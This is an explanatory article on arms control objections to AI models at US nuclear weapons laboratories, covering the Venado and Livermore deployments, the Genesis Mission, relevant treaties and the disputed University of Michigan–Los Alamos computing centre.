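# Arms control and nonproliferation objections to AI in nuclear weapons laboratories

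## The weapons laboratories, their AI models and the treaties at issue

The United States designs its nuclear warheads at three government laboratories: Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, whose main site is in Albuquerque. Since 2025 scientists at all three have had access to a commercial frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, on a classified supercomputer. The US government has also begun a larger programme to spread AI through its research laboratories, including the weapons complex. Disarmament advocates and some arms control scholars object that AI will speed the making of new warheads, that the work conflicts with the disarmament promise in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), and that it gives rival states a reason to build more. Laboratory, government and company officials reply that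 AI helps keep a smaller arsenal safe without test explosions, and that rivals are doing the same.

### What the laboratories do

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, oversees the three weapons laboratories and the factories that make warheads. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear parts of a warhead. Sandia designs most of the rest, such as the firing systems and the safety locks. A modern warhead explodes in two stages. In the first, high explosive squeezes a plutonium core, called the pit, until a chain reaction starts. The energy from that stage ignites the second, which is usually much more powerful.

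All three laboratories also do civilian science. Joshua Keating visited Los Alamos in January 2026 for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. He met chemists who use AI to design radiation therapies for cancer and saw a particle accelerator that both serves weapons research and makes medical isotopes. Critics of the laboratory point out that the vast majority of its budget still goes to weapons. The laboratory has around 18,000 employees and has resumed making pits.

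The laboratories used to find out whether a design worked by exploding it. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, then stopped. Under stockpile stewardship, which replaced testing, the laboratories judge the condition of warheads through computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*, by Sarah Scoles in Scientific American, described a Los Alamos facility where giant X-ray machines film mock weapon materials as they implode. Scientists check their simulation codes against such experiments and the records of the old tests.

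Bob Webster, the deputy director for weapons at Los Alamos, told Vox that computing in the 1980s was "extremely primitive" and could not have replaced new test data. Gary Grider, who directs the laboratory's high-performance computing, said scientists can now give a simulated weapon any defect they choose and "blow it up 1000 different ways". Grider was describing defects in an existing weapon, but a code that predicts how a damaged warhead behaves can also help predict how an altered one would, and much of the dispute concerns this double use. Mike Lang, of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, suggested that AI might go beyond upkeep by helping to find a less reactive high explosive or to make components cheaper and easier to manufacture.

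### OpenAI's model on Venado

On 30 January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, would install its "o-series" models on Venado, the laboratory's newest supercomputer. These reasoning models work through a problem in steps before they answer. The laboratory also announced its plan to move Venado to a classified network and open it to researchers from all three weapons laboratories. OpenAI added in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft and deploy o1 or another o-series model.

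In May, an OpenAI representative, with armed security, brought the weights of a model called o3 to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox. A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds, and anyone who has them can run the model without its maker's servers. The laboratory's computers are not connected to the wider internet, so staff could not use the model online as the public does.

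Venado ran open science projects in its first year, including work on materials, disease treatment and the electricity grid. On 28 August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that the machine had moved to a classified network "earlier this year" and was now running o3. Vox dates the move to August. The move cut off some unclassified projects. NNSA (2025) published nearly the same text as the laboratory on the same day, with "o-series" in place of o3.

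The August announcement lists the weapons scientists' uses of the model as the study of how plutonium ages, guardrails against biological threats and "other pressing national security research areas". Teresa Robbins, then acting head of NNSA, spoke of analysing diagnostic data, improving the design of experiments and running facilities better. These statements don't mention designing a new warhead, but they are short press statements about classified work, so the omission is weak evidence either way. Use is certainly heavy. Staff use the model from their desktop computers, as they would any chatbot, and Grider told Vox of being surprised at "how fast people became dependent on it".

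Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build two more machines, Mission and Vision, for Los Alamos on NVIDIA hardware. They will run conventional simulations and AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Mission is for weapons research, and Vision is for less sensitive science. Laboratory officials had expected both in the summer of 2026, but in July NNSA (2026) gave 2027 and 2028 as the dates for full deployment.

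### The other suppliers

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* announced that about 10,000 scientists and staff would get access to the company's Claude models, and it listed nuclear deterrence among the fields the work would support. This deployment is much broader than the one on Venado because it covers the whole staff of a laboratory that also does energy and materials research, so it is hard to tell from the headcount how much of the use concerns warheads.

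In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic after a quarrel over how the Pentagon could use its models. Claude was then available across Livermore, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, also designated the company a "supply chain risk". Salem (2026) discusses the consequences of that designation for the weapons complex in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*.

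Anthropic and NNSA had also worked together to keep nuclear knowledge away from the public. NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude in a secure environment to see what it would reveal. Anthropic reported that they then began developing safeguards with the company.

In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced an Amazon Web Services cloud environment authorised to process Secret/Restricted Data. Restricted Data is the legal category for information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons. The environment was the first cloud to receive this clearance across the whole weapons complex. It connects laboratories, factories and other sites so that warhead designers and builders can use the same tools. NNSA also intends to host its first Genesis Mission work there.

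### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. It directs the secretary of energy to combine the department's supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories into one system, and to demonstrate it on at least one problem within 270 days. The mission aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026).

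The order hints at warheads only through general references to national security and to the "production plants, and national security sites" that will take part. It requires a list of at least 20 scientific challenges and names six fields for them, which include biotechnology, fusion and semiconductors but not weapons.

The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, which followed in February 2026, is more explicit. Seven of its 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security, by Scoles's count in Scientific American. Three of the seven deal with threats from others: responding to a nuclear emergency, spotting signs of proliferation, and tracing nuclear material to its source. The other four relate to American warheads, as does a challenge outside the seven, on materials for "strategic deterrence".

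| Challenge bearing on warheads | What the AI would do |
|---|---|
| Accelerating Materials Discovery, Production, and Qualification for Strategic Deterrence | Screen materials in simulation, direct robotic laboratories, invent and test ways to purify plutonium |
| Harnessing America's Historic Nuclear Data and Research | Turn eight decades of paper, photographs and drawings, including test records, into data for simulations |
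| Increasing Experimental Capacity at Nuclear Research Facilities | Plan and steer experiments, and combine live results with simulation |
| Integrating Design and Production Operations for Nuclear Deterrence | Link designers and factories through a shared digital model, and adjust design and manufacture together |
| Streamlining Production, Removing Red Tape, and Ensuring Safety in the Nuclear Enterprise | Read safety rules, draft safety analyses and write work plans for hazardous sites |

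Both camps can find support in this list. The department expects the work on experiments to reduce the number of costly physical tests and speed decisions about stockpile stewardship, and it expects the digitised archive to help with treaty verification as well as research. Officials stress these purposes. In the challenge on design and production, however, the department promises new weapons systems "in a fraction of the traditional time and cost" and predicts a revolution in how the country designs and produces weapons, which goes beyond maintaining existing ones.

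The number of challenges is a poor guide to where the money goes. The Genesis Mission began with an announcement of $320 million and had grown into a $5 billion programme by July 2026. That month, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) reported that the two New Mexico laboratories would lead 13 projects in areas such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. A further $159 million in awards followed in October (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). Civilian projects can also have military uses. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a research scholar at the Institute for Law and AI who once worked at Livermore, told Scientific American that work on particle accelerators or advanced factories will have other applications. An accelerator can help show how particles behave inside a weapon.

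The first product of Genesis came from the weapons side. In June 2026 NNSA (2026) presented Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that the three laboratories and NNSA's Kansas City plant developed with AI, 3D printing and two supercomputers, Venado and Livermore's El Capitan. Crews dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over a test range in Utah. By NNSA's own account, its development was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing. Aires Tide is a proof of concept, however, while a warhead contains plutonium and has to pass a far more demanding certification.

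### Kinds of warhead work, and the treaties

Warhead "modernization" ranges from life extension, in which engineers replace aged parts so that an existing type can stay in service longer, to new-design warheads, whose nuclear components differ from those of any type already in the arsenal. The two sides often have different ends of this range in mind. The boundary is not sharp, because a refurbished warhead may receive a freshly made pit or a different high explosive, and a series of small changes can make a weapon somewhat different from the version that the United States once tested.

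Arms control specialists distinguish horizontal proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more states, from vertical proliferation, the growth or improvement of existing arsenals. The objection to AI in the weapons laboratories mainly concerns vertical proliferation, though critics also worry that a vertical build-up weakens the case against horizontal proliferation.

The NPT, in force since 1970, deals with both. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), and every other party promises not to acquire the weapons. In return, these parties get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment in Article VI, which obliges all parties to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. Article VI contains no numbers or deadline, which is one reason lawyers still argue about what it requires.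 India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force, because 44 named states must first ratify it and several have not. The United States signed it that year, but the Senate rejected ratification in 1999. Even so, states have largely observed the ban, and North Korea is the only country known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1998. The treaty does not restrict computer simulation, so the AI work at the laboratories does not breach it.

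New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, took effect in 2011 and held each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. The two governments used its single permitted extension in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, which ended the exchange of data, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. It had never restricted warhead design or laboratory research, so its expiry did not change what the laboratories may do. But if AI does make warheads quicker to produce, no treaty now limits how many the United States or Russia may deploy.

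### Laboratory work and launch decisions

Public debate often confuses AI in the laboratories with AI in command and control, the systems by which leaders receive warning of an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. The OpenAI model on Venado at Los Alamos helps scientists study weapons, and published accounts do not connect it to warning or launch systems. Angry Planet's *All Watched Over By Machines of Loving Grace*, a newsletter essay on AI and nuclear weapons, discusses the OpenAI deal directly before remarks on AI by General Anthony Cotton, then head of the command responsible for US nuclear forces. A reader could easily conclude from this order that ChatGPT had moved closer to launch decisions.

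Herbert Lin, who researches international security at Stanford University, told Scientific American that people who hear of AI and nuclear weapons together imagine a machine that decides to launch, which nobody in the military or the National Security Council wants. Lin places the uses of AI on a scale from stupid, such as AI control of launches, to benign, such as a grammar checker for a policy memo. Scoles puts the Genesis work somewhere between the two. One Genesis challenge comes closer to decisions in a crisis. The Department of Energy wants a system for nuclear emergencies that combines sensor readings, simulations and intelligence reports into real-time advice, and it writes of "embedding AI into critical decision loops", with human approval. Lin's warning that AI is no "oracle" applies to this system, although it is meant for emergency response rather than launch decisions.

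Military staff also use AI in ways that belong to neither category. In spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report indicating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) recounts, from CNN's reporting, that the US military prepared to intercept the ship by force. A ban on AI in the weapons laboratories would not have prevented this. A rule that only a human may order a nuclear launch, which Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed in principle in November 2024, leaves the laboratories free to use AI on warheads.

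## The disarmament advocates' case and the Michigan dispute

Disarmament advocates object to the laboratory work itself, regardless of who has the authority to order a launch. They argue that the United States set up stockpile stewardship to maintain its warheads, not to improve them, and that the programme now supports new-design warheads. They say AI speeds that shift and adds capacity for it, that each gain gives other nuclear states a reason to respond, and that the public sees less and less of what the laboratories do. Physicists make the historical argument, watchdog groups near the laboratories make most of the rest, and all of them oppose a planned computing centre in Michigan.

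### From upkeep to new designs

Stewart Prager is a professor of astrophysical sciences at Princeton University who also works with its Program on Science and Global Security. Dylan Spaulding is a senior scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. Both spoke to Epperson (2026) for the Michigan Advance article *U-M’s proposed computing center draws concerns over role in nuclear weapons modernization*. Prager recalled that documents from the start of stewardship stated that it "will not be used to develop any new capabilities. Period." He argued that simulation and experiment have since improved so much that the United States can use what it learns from them to improve its weapons and develop new ones.

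The founding documents support Prager only in part. Congress ordered the programme in the defence authorisation act of November 1993, which required the secretary of energy to preserve the country's core competencies in nuclear weapons, including weapons design. The act also calls for more computing power to simulate detonations. Its section on stewardship contains no promise about new capabilities. Another section forbade research that could lead to production of a new warhead below five kilotons, but Congress repealed that ban in 2003. The clearest pledge came from the Clinton administration, whose Nuclear Posture Review of 1994 ruled out production of new-design warheads. The same review directed the Department of Energy to keep the ability to design, make and certify them, and the pledge did not bind later administrations. Epperson's article does not identify the documents Prager meant,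 and some may contain a stronger statement.

Spaulding's version is easier to defend because it claims only that the programme's purpose has changed, not that anyone broke a promise. Spaulding described a "paradigm shift" in which a programme that "has not previously introduced new designs to the nuclear arsenal" is now doing so with one of the new warheads, which the article does not name. Spaulding also cites unprecedented budgets and how openly the government now speaks of wanting new weapons as signs of the shift. The United States has about 3,700 warheads in its stockpile and has committed close to $2 trillion to overhauling them and their delivery systems.

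Prager and Spaulding both see a clear line between maintaining existing weapons and designing new ones. Steve Ceccio, who leads the Michigan project for the university, told Epperson that there isn't one: "It's all a continuum of activities." Ceccio was defending the work on the grounds that all of it serves national security. But if he is right, it is hard to assure anyone that a computer will serve only the existing stockpile, and even harder to check that it does.

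### Speed, rivalry and secrecy

Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors the Livermore laboratory in California, has applied the argument to the Genesis Mission. It worries mainly that AI could help the weapons complex "move faster while public oversight stays the same or becomes even harder". Officials have linked Genesis to future weapons capabilities, which lends some support to this worry but does not show whether AI has sped up the development of a new warhead.

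The group puts weapons activities at roughly 89% of Livermore's requested budget for the 2027 fiscal year, and infers that most of the laboratory's AI work must relate to weapons too. The budget share shows who pays for most of the laboratory's work, which the number of Claude users there does not show. The inference about AI is weaker, because "weapons activities" also covers the upkeep of old warheads, the supercomputers used for stockpile stewardship and the National Ignition Facility, whose lasers briefly create conditions like those in an exploding weapon. The budget share therefore doesn't show how much money goes to new designs, and the laboratory may use AI more heavily in some fields than in others.

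In July 2026 Livermore announced that it would lead 10 first-phase Genesis projects and take part in 19 more, on subjects such as nuclear physics, laser-plasma experiments and the manufacture of fusion targets. Tri-Valley CAREs argues that even basic science projects may strengthen the staff, facilities and models that weapons work uses. This is plausible but applies to almost any physics at a weapons laboratory, with or without AI. The group's complaint about disclosure is stronger, because Livermore did not announce how much money each project would get, which buildings it would use or whether it was connected to classified programmes.

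Tri-Valley CAREs also warns about the Genesis plan to have AI draft safety analyses, which could worry a supporter of the arsenal just as much. An AI summary that omits a hazard might be annoying in an ordinary office, the group argues, but at Livermore it could affect what protective equipment a worker wears near high explosives or radiation. The group asks for rules on when staff may use AI, independent checks of its output, records of uncertainty and clear responsibility for mistakes.

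Secrecy makes such checks difficult. Residents near Livermore have followed the laboratory's work through environmental reports, safety analyses, regulatory records and minutes of meetings. They will learn less from those documents if staff reach decisions using classified data, a company's proprietary software and unpublished model outputs. The laboratories kept secrets long before AI, so the group's point is about an increase in secrecy, which outsiders cannot easily measure.

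The claim about an arms race is the least developed part of the case. Prager called the American programme "proliferative" and "one element that fuels a nuclear arms race", but Epperson quotes no account of how this happens. One likely mechanism is that a rival government, unable to inspect classified simulations, sees the budgets and the speeches, assumes that the simulations have succeeded, and builds accordingly. The Pentagon has already cited the need to face two nuclear rivals, Russia and China, as a reason for American modernization, so each side can use the other's programme to justify its own. Prager also suggested that the United States may be violating the test ban treaty, which does not cover simulations, and other critics argue that the work breaks Article VI of the NPT.

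Two New Mexico groups link the laboratories' computers to weapons production. Jay Coghlan, executive director of Nuclear Watch New Mexico, sees a "Silicon Valley-Pentagon-Wall Street complex" replacing the military-industrial complex that President Eisenhower warned of. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against pit production, hosts the Exchange Monitor's *New Mexico town passes resolution opposing pit production* (2026) on its website. In June the town of Taos asked for further environmental review of plans to make more pits at Los Alamos. Its resolution cited an NNSA memorandum of 11 February, *Responsive Today, Dominant Tomorrow*, which sets a near-term goal of at least 60 pits a year at the laboratory and aims to make 100 possible. The groups see the pits as evidence that the new warheads are more than a research topic. But new pits can also go into existing warhead types, so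 the production goal alone doesn't show what they are for.

### A computing centre in Ypsilanti Township

The University of Michigan and Los Alamos announced their joint project in December 2024. The university's announcement, *U-M, Los Alamos National Laboratory to jointly develop Michigan-based AI research center* (2024), described it as a centre for AI research. The university now prefers the term "research computing center" and says the building is not a commercial data centre. The chosen site is in Ypsilanti Township, a separate jurisdiction from the neighbouring city of Ypsilanti and a short drive from the university's Ann Arbor campus.

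The centre would have a classified facility of 240,000 square feet for federal research and an open one of about 50,000 square feet for academics, giving Los Alamos about five sixths of the space. Opponents often cite a figure of 90%, which is the laboratory's approximate share of the power and computing capacity, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *University of Michigan regents override community opposition* (2026), a report hostile to the project. The centre would draw about 50 megawatts when it opens and up to 100 later. The university has not said how fast the computers will be, and Ceccio promised only that they would improve on the machines Los Alamos has now.

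The university estimates the cost at $1.25 billion:

| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Los Alamos, direct contribution | $300 million |
| University, direct contribution | $220 million |
| Financing that the university would arrange | $630 million |
| State of Michigan grant | $100 million |

The Los Alamos share is in doubt. Domenico Grasso, the university's president, wrote to Representative Debbie Dingell in October 2026 that the laboratory had made "no commitment of funds". In November Ceccio said the laboratory would invest nothing upfront but would help defray the cost, which the World Socialist Web Site takes to mean paying rent. *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"* (Giella, 2026) reports that a Los Alamos spokesperson then told Newsweek that the classified centre does not appear in NNSA's budget plans for later years. The University of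 Michigan's project page still lists the $300 million. Unless Los Alamos signs a further agreement, the university could end up with a building designed mainly for a tenant that has not committed to using it.

Joy Rohde, a historian at the university, raised the money as part of a wider criticism in *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?* (2026). Rohde compared the $850 million that the university would contribute or arrange with the $699 million of its own money it spent on research in the 2025 fiscal year, and concluded that support for Los Alamos would "dwarf" everything else. This compares a one-off building cost, most of it borrowed and perhaps partly recoverable from the tenant, with a single year's research spending. The university's direct contribution of $220 million is less than a third of that year's spending.

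### What Los Alamos would do there

On 29 January 2026, at an open house in the township, a student reporter asked Patrick Fitch, Los Alamos's deputy director for science, technology and engineering, whether the laboratory would use its part of the centre for nuclear weapons research. "The short answer is yes," Fitch replied, according to The Michigan Daily's *Los Alamos confirms UMich data center to be used for nuclear weapons* (2026). He described a loop in which national security spending feeds basic science, and what scientists learn from the civilian work "spins into nuclear weapons". Tri-Valley CAREs makes much the same claim about Livermore, but Fitch presented it as a benefit.

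*Proposed UMich data center would support Los Alamos nuclear weapons research* (Exchange Monitor, 2026) reports that two computers would together need 55 megawatts and that the work would include research on plutonium pits. Fitch added that one of the computers would handle "secret restricted data". This fits badly with the university's assurance to worried residents, on its project page, that facilities handling "sensitive information" belong at specialised federal sites, away from university research. The same page allots most of the building to a federal facility that will do classified research.

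In a letter of 24 June, Dingell (2026), the Democrat who represents the area in Congress, put 21 questions to Grasso and to Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos. Dingell mostly complained of poor communication and did not argue for disarmament. The first five questions concerned weapons, and several of them asked whether the centre would produce weapons or nuclear materials. The two men could simply answer no to these, because nobody had proposed to make weapons there. When the laboratory gave residents a similar promise in September, Coghlan responded, "Duh, yeah, you're not going to bring plutonium to Ypsilanti", as Gault (2026) reported in *University Approves Nuclear Weapons Data Center, Township Vows to Fight On*.

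Dingell's third question, on how weapons modelling would advance military technology, drew a fuller answer. In their reply of 10 July, Grasso (2026) and Mason wrote that research at the centre could serve the laboratory's core mission of "providing nuclear deterrence options for the U.S. military". They distinguished modelling from manufacturing and testing, and pointed to other uses of the laboratory's computers, such as predicting wildfires and protecting the power grid. The university's project page describes the weapons work more narrowly, as keeping the existing stockpile safe and reliable without live tests, but neither text excludes new weapon designs.

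The centre's connection with AI is looser than the first announcement suggested. The July letter lists AI among the centre's fields, and Epperson points out that more computing power would give Los Alamos more room to use language models in weapons research. The simulation programme that would use the machines also includes AI in its plans for 2030. But weapons codes that don't use AI need large computers too, and neither the letter nor the project page names an AI model that would run there. Coghlan called the centre "the clearest example of the pending merger of AI and nuclear weapons". The Venado deployment seems a clearer example, since o3 already runs there. The World Socialist Web Site ties the centre to AI in nuclear command and control, but the university has ruled out any operational role in a conflict or national emergency.

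### Opponents who object to the weapons

The city of Ypsilanti first opposed the project on these grounds on 21 October 2025, when its council passed a resolution against it, according to WEMU's *Ypsilanti City Council votes to oppose U-M/Los Alamos Facility* (2025). Opponents feared that the project would damage the environment and that the research would lead to more nuclear weapons. Council member Amber Fellows recalled the atomic bombings of 80 years before. The city has just over 20,000 residents, according to 404 Media's *A Small Town Is Fighting a $1.2 Billion AI Datacenter*, and the site lies outside its boundary, so the resolution was more a statement of principle than an obstacle.

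The Graduate Employees Organization, the union of the university's graduate workers, makes the most direct disarmament demand. Nathan Kim, a doctoral student and one of its organisers, says the centre "should not be built anywhere." The organisers have circulated a petition, held a meeting in July and tried to find out who at the university decides on the project. They refuse to let their labour serve American military power, and Kim has argued that a university can support the development of new weapons without assembling any. The union's campaign is separate from those of the township and Stop the Data Center, a local group that favours direct action.

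Rohde objects to the effect of weapons work on universities. After the Second World War the University of Michigan ran the Willow Run Laboratories, a largely classified military research centre about fifteen miles from downtown Ann Arbor. In the 1950s a committee of its scientists and engineers could not "agree on any basic justification" for the university's part in this weapons research, but decided that the money was too good to give up. The university then offered faculty small grants for work with possible uses in combat surveillance. Psychologists recast their studies of cognition in those terms, and philosophers adapted their theories of logic. Military sponsors called the practice "painting projects blue". Rohde expects a similar effect on scientific computing, with weaker supervision. A committee of university officials with security clearances reviewed the Willow Run contracts,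 whereas officials now admit that they will probably not know what Los Alamos does in its part of the new centre.

The university replies that the two institutions have long worked together, with nearly 2,000 joint publications and a $40 million portfolio of research contracts, and that its own researchers will do only open science. Spaulding agrees that such partnerships have a long history, but says the level of classification looks unusual and "suggests that it may be sort of taking a more aggressive approach" to weapons science.

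If the regents, the university's elected governing board, had voted the project down, the effect on American weapons research would have been uncertain. Grasso and Mason wrote that Los Alamos is already expanding its computing facilities in New Mexico and looking at options for more. Rohde reports that the laboratory is running short of space there, and of the water that large computers need. Cancelling the Michigan centre would have held the weapons programme back only if Los Alamos failed to find space and water elsewhere. It would, however, have kept one university out of the work, which is what Kim and Rohde mainly want.

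### Objections to the site

The township at first objected only to the project's location. In August 2025 its board asked the university to move the project to land beside Willow Run Airport, Planet Detroit reported. On 31 March 2026 it voted unanimously to oppose a Los Alamos facility anywhere in the township, according to The Sun Times News' *Ypsilanti Township Plans More Action Against Proposed Los Alamos Facility* (2026). The university kept studying both sites and in August chose the Textile Road property because the old industrial land at Willow Run had contamination and complicated ownership.

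Most of the remaining local objections would apply to any large computing centre, including one for cancer research. Giella and Allnutt (2026), in *University of Michigan regents approve $785 million Los Alamos computing center project*, describe them, and the university has answered each:

| Objection | University's answer |
|---|---|
| Water use, which the university puts at up to 650,000 gallons a day at full size | It is studying other cooling methods, including reclaimed wastewater, and will take nothing from the Huron River or local groundwater |
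| Strain on the electricity supply | It will pay for a dedicated substation |
| Noise and generator fumes | It expects 40 to 50 decibels from the building, and backup generators for a tenth of the load |
| Possible Native American burial and cultural sites | A preliminary search found no artefacts |
| Freedom from local zoning and property tax | It has promised $5 million over five years to the greater Ypsilanti area |

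In July Grasso and Mason wrote that the centre would have no noise from combustion engines. The design has since changed, and the project page now describes backup generators that burn a fuel made from vegetable oil.

Because the university does not have to obey local zoning rules, the township has tried to use its control over utilities. According to Ypsilanti Township's *Data Center Information*, the local water authority voted on 22 April, at the township's request, for a 12-month moratorium on water and sewer service to data centres and AI computing facilities. In August the township added a moratorium on large utility structures, which could affect the substation. The water moratorium will expire in April 2027 unless the authority renews it, and the university does not plan to start building until late that year, so as things stand it would delay the project only slightly.

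The fear of becoming a target is part of both the weapons argument and the argument over the site. In its March resolution, a few weeks after the war with Iran began, the board called the centre a "Tier 1 High Value Target Risk". Around the same time, the township's attorney, Douglas Winters, was warning that the project had put "a big bulls eye target on this entire township", according to 404 Media's *Tiny Township Fears Iran Drone Strikes Because of New Nuclear Weapons Datacenter*. Dingell repeated the label in her June letter as if it were official. Grasso and Mason replied that no state or federal agency had assigned it and that the phrase came from the township. Prager and Spaulding, who have good reason to stress the project's dangers, also think an attack unlikely.

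The fear that Iran might bomb the center depends on its weapons work, but moving the center would address that fear. Brenda Stumbo, the township supervisor, said in WEMU's *Ypsilanti Township holding U-M/Los Alamos Center update meeting Wednesday* (2026) that Los Alamos "needs to be on a military base where it can be protected". Disarmament advocates would gain nothing from moving the weapons work to a base.

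### The regents' vote

On 19 November 2026 the regents voted 7–1 to approve up to $785 million for construction. About 200 students, graduate workers and residents protested outside. An electricians' union representative spoke in favour, citing more than 300 jobs for its members. Paul Brown, the only regent to vote no, had called in August for a halt because the university had not properly consulted the people most affected, and had said the project looked "like environmental racism". His objections concerned consent and fairness, and would have applied to a civilian centre as well.

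The township has said it will sue, according to *U-M Regents approve 'research computing center' in Ypsilanti Township* (Samilton, 2026). Michigan House Democrats introduced a bill in June to end the university's power to buy land without regard to local rules. Environmental studies will continue until March 2027. The university says operations will begin in 2030, while Newsweek reported 2031. Los Alamos maintains that every activity at the centre will need its own agreement on terms and funding, and that neither institution has any obligation to the other beyond the memorandum of understanding they signed at the start.

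## The case made by the laboratories and the US government

Los Alamos wants more computers, in Michigan or elsewhere, because its leaders think AI and simulation help them do work the country needs. They and other officials say that existing warheads must be safe and work, that AI continues a history of computing that began in 1943, that rivals are modernizing, and that much of the work has nothing to do with weapons. These arguments have different aims, and some are much better responses to the critics than others.

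### Weapons that have to work

Bob Webster, the laboratory's deputy director for weapons, told Vox, "We don't build the weapons to do something stupid." A warhead should never explode by accident and should explode if the president orders it. Even someone who wants to abolish nuclear weapons can accept this, because disarmament would take many years and the remaining warheads would need looking after in the meantime.

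Mike Lang hopes AI might find a less reactive explosive that would make weapons safer. He told Vox that a worker could drop it and nothing would happen. In 1966, the conventional explosive in two American hydrogen bombs went off when they fell near Palomares, Spain, scattering plutonium over the countryside. Lang would also like an explosive made without toxic chemicals.

A safer explosive can lead to a substantially different warhead design, however, because less reactive explosives generally release less energy and designers may have to change the pit as well. The cheaper, simpler components that Lang also mentioned would help a government that wanted more warheads as much as one that wanted safer ones.

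The laboratories also do not need frontier models to maintain the arsenal today. For an October 2025 hearing, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked David Beck, President Trump's nominee to run NNSA's warhead programmes, whether the United States could already ensure a safe and reliable stockpile without explosive testing. In his written answers, *Advance Policy Questions for David Beck*, he said yes and noted that the laboratory directors and the commander of US nuclear forces had judged the deployed weapons safe and effective since testing stopped in 1992. Most of that record predates any frontier model. AI may still help as the warheads age, but officials are asking for an improvement to a method that already works.

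The safety argument also depends on the caution of the people who do the work. Kim Budil, the director of Livermore, discussed this caution with Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, at a public event in OpenAI's *Building the Future of AI* (2026). Budil said the laboratories had good reasons for training staff to work in a "very deliberate and thoughtful and conservative way", but that this approach was "not really fit for purpose" now. Weapons staff used to adopt new tools at their own pace, Budil said, and managers should now push them. Budil wants systems that are both trusted and fast. People who support the arsenal because the laboratories are careful have reason to want to see those systems before staff give up their cautious habits.

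### Computing since 1943

Vox begins its account of Los Alamos with a contest in the autumn of 1943, when the physicists Nicholas Metropolis and Richard Feynman set IBM punch-card machines against people with desk calculators. The people kept pace for two days, then tired and fell behind. Laboratory scientists later used ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to test whether a thermonuclear weapon was feasible. The laboratory got its own computer, MANIAC, in the early 1950s, and a Cray-1, then the fastest computer in the world, in 1976.

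At the OpenAI event, Mason called AI "the natural extension of computing", which had always been part of the laboratory's research and design. Alex Scheinker, a physicist who uses AI to run the Los Alamos particle accelerator, described AI to Vox as "just more math".

Herbert Lin, who is outside the laboratories, reached a similar view. "AI is just another way of doing computers," Lin told Scientific American, and since computers can be applied to everything, AI can be applied to "everything in weapons". Joshua Keating, who reported the Vox story, was less worried about AI than about the people who use it. "It's the nuclear weapons you should be worried about more than the AI," he said on the Lawfare podcast *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026). He was speaking mostly about launch decisions.

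If Lin is right, the critics object to designing nuclear weapons by any means, not to AI in particular, and would have objected equally to the Cray supercomputer. Prager and Kim would probably accept this, since both object to the weapons themselves. But Lin's view helps the officials less than they might hope. "Everything in weapons" includes new designs, and the early computers at Los Alamos helped create the hydrogen bomb, which was far more destructive than any weapon the laboratory had built before. That history gives no assurance that AI will be used only to maintain existing weapons.

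In the 2025 essay *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin starts from the same premise, that machine learning is another way to program a computer, but also explains how it differs from ordinary code. A person can in principle follow ordinary code from input to output, whereas a trained model stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers that nobody can read as rules. Lin adds that users can recognise a bad output only if they can test it against some known truth. In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 talk to the Pugwash movement of scientists concerned with disarmament, Lin makes the related point that statistical explanations are sometimes not enough and people need to know the cause.

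The laboratory directors agree about testing. One of them said at the OpenAI event that AI puts a "premium" on validation, meaning checks against experiment, because people don't understand well how it reaches its conclusions. The laboratories can compare a prediction about an existing warhead with records of past explosions, but they have much less to go on for a design far from anything the country has exploded. Lin's continuity argument is therefore stronger for maintenance, which the critics mind least, than for the new designs they most want to prevent.

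Officials sometimes describe AI in grander terms. NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, ranks it first among "game-changing technologies", and the Genesis order invokes the Manhattan Project. The two descriptions are compatible if AI is a large advance within a long-running development. But in that case Lin's point does not answer Tri-Valley CAREs, whose complaint is about speed.

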